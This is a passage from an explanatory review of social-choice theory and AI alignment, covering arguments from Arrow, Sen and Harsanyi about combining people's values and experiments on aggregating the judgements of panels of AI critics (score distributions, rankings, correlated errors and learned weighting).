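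Mishra also claims that RLHF can't align a model with everyone's values. This argument rests on a different theorem, Sen's liberal paradox, by which society can't always respect unanimous preferences while letting at least two people each decide some private matter. In Mishra's example, a model can call a political party fascist, deny that it is, or say that the matter is complicated. One person ranks these "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and another ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Suppose the first may decide between "fascist" and "not fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated". Their decisions put "fascist" above "not fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". But both prefer "complicated" to "fascist", so the combined ranking is a cycle. The same can happen on a panel that lets its privacy critic decide privacy questions and its security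 critic decide security questions.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is less worried about Arrow's theorem. He attributes the impossibility to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: people's preferences can't be compared, and the procedure must give people no reason to misreport them. The second constraint is a condition of Gibbard's theorem, not Arrow's. An AI system can't compare Ann's preferences with Bob's any better than a government can, unless someone supplies the comparisons or the system finds better evidence for them.

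Eckersley thinks theorems about the value of different possible populations are a more serious problem. They show that certain attractive principles lead to a cycle in the ranking, even if we know everyone's welfare exactly and can compare it between people, so cardinal utilities don't help. He therefore suggests that AI systems leave some comparisons between outcomes open. He proves that breaking such a cycle requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open. If only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity.

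A similar debate concerns coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would have to combine many people's wishes, so some participants in an online discussion wondered whether Arrow's theorem rules it out. One participant suggested that the theorem might not apply because human preferences may be cardinal. Another replied that Schmeidler and Kalai had extended Arrow's theorem to cardinal preferences using a continuity axiom, and that any AI that models people with VNM utilities must accept this axiom.

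That reply confuses two axioms. The VNM continuity axiom is about one person's preferences among lotteries, while Schmeidler and Kalai's is about how society's preferences respond to small changes in people's preferences. An AI can accept the first and reject the second. Still, cardinal utilities alone don't rescue the proposal, because Sen's proof uses no continuity axiom. Others in the discussion objected that these theorems don't apply if the AI adds people's actual utility functions, but someone would first have to choose a unit for each function.

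Harsanyi's theorem has seemed more promising. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that an AI with VNM preferences must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, or it may choose something worse for everyone. One commenter imagines two agents, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. If an AI simply makes paperclips or simply makes staples, one agent is worse off than if they had fought, but a fair coin toss gives each a 50% chance. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off in expectation therefore has to prefer the toss to either result, which violates the independence axiom. Diamond wanted the toss for fairness, but here the AI needs it to keep both agents from opposing the AI.

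Another reader raised the problem of differing beliefs. The post's author replied that the AI could consider what everyone would want if they shared the AI's more accurate probabilities. This avoids spurious unanimity, but people who distrust the AI's forecasts may not accept the result.

Tan and colleagues object to using Harsanyi's theorem in this way. They doubt that people's preferences are complete enough for utility functions to represent them, and they think any comparison between people needs an ethical justification that utility theory can't provide. They also distinguish the preferences that developers collect from the welfare that a utilitarian wants to add up. Users who say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories may be reporting how much pleasure it would give them, not whether it would be right to build it. If most raters don't notice a demeaning stereotype,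 averaging their ratings of harmfulness will hide the harm. In such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, or giving more weight to the people the harm affects most.

Their last objection is political. They argue that no company or government able to build an AI that impartially serves everyone's combined preferences has an incentive to do so. They would prefer people to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars. This objection applies mainly to a single system that tries to act for all of humanity. A panel that checks building plans for cost and safety needs agreement only on how much extra cost a given reduction in risk is worth.

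## What do experiments show about combining AI critics' judgements?

Researchers have tried many ways of combining AI critics' judgements, and usually assess a method by how well its results agree with human labels, such as ratings of a summary or votes on which of two answers is better. These experiments therefore treat the critics as an estimation panel, whose members all look for the same answer. They can show which method finds that answer most often, but not how to weigh the interests of people who want different things, because the labels already define the right answer.

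### Do scores carry more information than votes or rankings?

When a language model scores an answer from 1 to 9, it first calculates a probability for each possible score. Developers often keep only the most likely score. Suppose a critic gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the answers tie. But the mean score is 3.6 for the first answer and 4.4 for the second.

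*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. It tested four models, each on its own rather than in a panel. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 such pairs, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% when it scored each answer separately and gave no reasons first. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

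Most of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. The probabilities therefore contain information that a single whole-number score leaves out, but this information may be purely ordinal.

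Asking the critic to explain its reasoning first tends to remove this information. With reasoning, GPT-4o's probabilities were concentrated on fewer scores, so the mean was closer to the most likely score. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of a critic's scores, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the full probabilities that six small models, acting as critics, give to each possible score. A neural network learns from human ratings how much weight to give each critic on each item. The method raises each critic's probability for a score to the power of that critic's weight and multiplies the results, much as Dietrich's geometric rule combines beliefs. The final score is the mean of the resulting distribution.

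Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten combinations of a dataset and a scoring scale, covering summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation. They measured success by the rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if the critics put the items in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.383 with learned weights and 0.304 with equal weights. The best single critic in each combination averaged 0.341, so the panel with equal weights did worse on average than its best member. The learned weights' lead over that critic was too small to rule out chance. After six more combinations were added without changing the method, the lead averaged 0.039 over all 16 and was statistically significant. However, some combinations share items, so they aren't 16 independent tests.

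The comparison with equal weights shows the benefit of choosing weights item by item. It doesn't show that full distributions are better than single scores, because both methods used full distributions.

Liu and colleagues also varied the range of scores that critics could give, from 1–3 up to 1–100. The range affected how well the scores agreed with human ratings, and each of the five ranges worked best for at least one combination of model and dataset. If the scores were truly cardinal, changing the range would have changed only their zero and unit. Rescaling all the scores to 0–1 therefore doesn't remove the effect of the original range.

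Rankings alone can also be useful. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer the same questions and then each rank all six answers, including its own. They combined the rankings with several voting rules and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They favour the Kemeny–Young rule, which counts the pairs that a possible ranking orders differently from each model's ranking, and chooses the ranking with the lowest total.

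On a set of general questions, the Kemeny–Young rankings had an average correlation of 0.367 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.313 for the best single critic, 0.302 for the Borda count and −0.151 for instant runoff. But by another measure of correlation, Dodgson's rule did slightly better than Kemeny–Young (0.370 to 0.362). On MMLU, the test covering 57 subjects, ranking the models by how many questions they answered correctly also agreed better with the public than Kemeny–Young did (0.932 to 0.919).

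These correlations are hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues used the same public ranking of models as the benchmark for every question in a set. The best model overall doesn't give the best answer to every question, so even a perfect panel's correlation would be below 1. The critics gave no scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether scores would have worked better than rankings.

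### Does the combination rule change the result?

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models as lawyers in *DLawBench*. Each model interviewed simulated clients and wrote a legal memo for each case. Three critics checked the conversation and memo against legal experts' lists of facts and points. Most scores are the share of these items the model got right. The researchers normally used the median of the three critics' scores, but if a critic came from the same company as the model, they left out that critic's score and took the mean of the other two.

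To see whether this choice mattered, they recalculated the three-critic results using the mean. They report 168,383 observations, although the counts in their table add up to more. Scores for covering the right legal issues changed by an average of 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, and just over half changed by more than 0.05. Scores for getting the facts into the memo changed by an average of 0.037.

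The median and mean differ most when two critics give a score of 1 and the third gives 0, which makes the median 1 and the mean 0.67. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because it works like a majority vote, so one unusually strict or lenient critic can't pull the result away from the other two. But this is a weakness if the third critic has found a serious mistake that the others missed, since the mean would at least lower the score.

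This comparison shows how far the scores move, but it doesn't show which rule is more accurate or whether the ranking of the 26 models would change. Small changes could reorder the models in fifth to tenth place, whose average legal reasoning scores were between 0.415 and 0.440. But Zhang and colleagues report the size of the changes and not their direction, and increases and decreases partly cancel out when we average over many cases.

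People who design benchmarks face the same choice when they combine results from many tasks into one ranking of models. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt treated the tasks as voters and used Arrow's theorem to analyse such benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues credit them with identifying a trade-off between diversity and stability. When the tasks rank the models very differently, changes that should be irrelevant can more easily alter the overall ranking.

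An example from Gordienko and colleagues shows how this happens, with performance measures rather than tasks as the voters. They ranked 15 models on a world history test by each model's average place for accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's place for speed but not GPT-3.5's.

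Averaging the original scores prevents this, because adding Llama 2 doesn't change any other model's accuracy or speed. But averaging requires an exchange rate between accuracy and speed. Range normalisation would supply one, though it allows the same kind of reversal.

Gordienko and colleagues followed up on Zhang and Hardt's work by asking when the difficulty disappears. They found that majority voting was most reliable when the measures were alike, which fits the earlier trade-off.

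### Do critics make independent mistakes?

A panel of critics improves on its members if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on the datasets MNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. In MNLI and SNLI, the critics had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. For each item in these three datasets, the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct.

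Kohli took the panel's majority vote on 1,000 items from each dataset and compared it with the best single critic. The table also shows how accurate the panel would have been if its members had made the same kinds of mistakes independently.

| Dataset | Panel | Best critic | Panel if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
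| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The last column estimates how many independent critics would be worth as much as the nine. If k critics have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The number of effective votes from nine critics falls from nine when their errors are uncorrelated to one when they always make the same mistakes. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more critics with the same average correlation would raise this number towards 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never above it.

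Errors can be correlated just because some items are harder than others. Kohli allowed for this by dividing the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them. On MNLI, this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if errors were independent. Using ten levels explained more, but at least two thirds of the gap remained on every dataset. Some of the rest may also be due to difficulty, because items that are easy for people can be hard for language models.

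All nine critics agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the critics' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Under a Pareto condition, the panel would have to accept every unanimous verdict, including the wrong ones.

Choosing critics from different developers didn't help much. The correlation between two critics averaged 0.39 if they came from different developers and about 0.44 if they came from the same one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best critic from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

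Despite the results in the table, a panel can still be useful, because a developer needs correct answers to test the critics on before picking the best one, and the best critic on MNLI wasn't the best on SNLI. On MNLI, the nine critics were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a critic picked at random would be on average.

The results also depend on counting the most common human answer as correct. When people disagree about an item, several critics may share a reasonable minority interpretation and be marked wrong. This can't fully explain the low number of effective votes, because the panel had only 2.67 even on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

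For comparison, Kohli estimates that panels of people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets with human answers. But this estimate comes from drawing at random from the human answers to each item, so it leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

### Can a better rule correct for shared mistakes?

Kohli tried several alternatives to a simple majority. Weighting each critic by its accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another method, which estimates each critic's error rates from the pattern of votes, assuming that errors are independent given the right answer, scored 70.7%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Using the correlations to set the weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the critics,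 not the voting rule.

Dependence between critics can also be informative. Suppose each of ten critics approves half of all sound plans and half of all flawed ones. We can't distinguish sound plans from flawed ones by looking at a single vote or at which side has the majority. But suppose the critics vote independently on sound plans and always vote together on flawed ones. A sound plan then gets a unanimous vote, for or against, only once in 512 times, so we can classify nearly every plan correctly by treating any unanimous vote, even unanimous approval, as a sign of a flaw.

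*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a result of this kind and proposes a method that uses such patterns. The method estimates how strongly each pair of critics tends to vote together, and in its fullest version this estimate can depend on the right answer. It learns from a large number of votes, without being given the correct answers.

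The experiments combined the judgements of six AI critics on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Fixed dependence | Dependence varies with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
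| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli found, which suggests that the choice of rule can matter even when critics share mistakes. The number of effective votes depends only on the average correlation, so it doesn't capture everything in the pattern of votes. Kohli also didn't test a rule that lets the dependence between critics vary with the right answer.

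The two studies don't directly contradict each other, though, because they used different tasks and sets of critics. Balasubramanian and colleagues also compare their method with majority voting rather than with the best single critic, and the best single critic was the harder test for Kohli's panel.

Panel members may also share a bias towards their own answers. In the experiment with six models ranking each other, Claude 3.5 Haiku placed its own answers to the general questions 0.9 places higher on average than the other models did. When Gao and colleagues combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young rule, including the models' rankings of themselves made almost no difference to Haiku's average place, but it improved the average place of the newest version of GPT-4o in the study by 0.3.

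### What if the people behind the labels disagree?

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, come closest to testing a panel on conflicting preferences. Ten critics, each using a different criterion such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, scored 2,000 answers. In place of human raters, a language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Each answer received a rating from one character chosen at random.

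A small neural network trained to predict the ratings from the critics' scores explained 57.8% of their variation, compared with 49.8% for the mean of the ten scores and 35.3% for the best single critic. Simple linear rescaling alone explained 54.4%, so more than half of the network's gain over the mean came from rescaling the scores.

The training also determines how much weight each character gets. It minimises the average squared error, and if an answer's rating comes from a random character, the prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of all 14 characters' ratings. The network therefore learns to approximate a sum with equal weights, with no adjustment for how each character uses the 0 to 10 scale. When Sprejer and colleagues trained a similar system directly on the average ratings, it explained 69.5% of the variation. This shows that the average is easier to predict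 than a random character's rating, but not that it is a fair compromise between the characters.

The learned combinations also don't show which criteria ought to matter. In one of them, harmlessness was among the three criteria that contributed least. This may be accurate for predicting how these characters rate these answers, but it doesn't show that a panel checking dangerous plans can ignore harmlessness.

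When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the scales by making the critics too strict or too generous, the learned combinations lost much less accuracy than the simple mean. Distorting the ratings used for training reduced their accuracy more. In one test, when half of the characters squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8, the learned combinations explained less than 40% of the variation.

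Developers can correct a critic's scale by comparing its scores with human ratings, but they have no similar way to check the scales of the people who give those ratings. Someone who only uses scores from 2 to 8 may have weaker preferences than others, or may just dislike extreme numbers. Stretching their ratings to run from 0 to 10 assumes that they dislike extreme numbers, while leaving the ratings alone assumes that their preferences are weaker.
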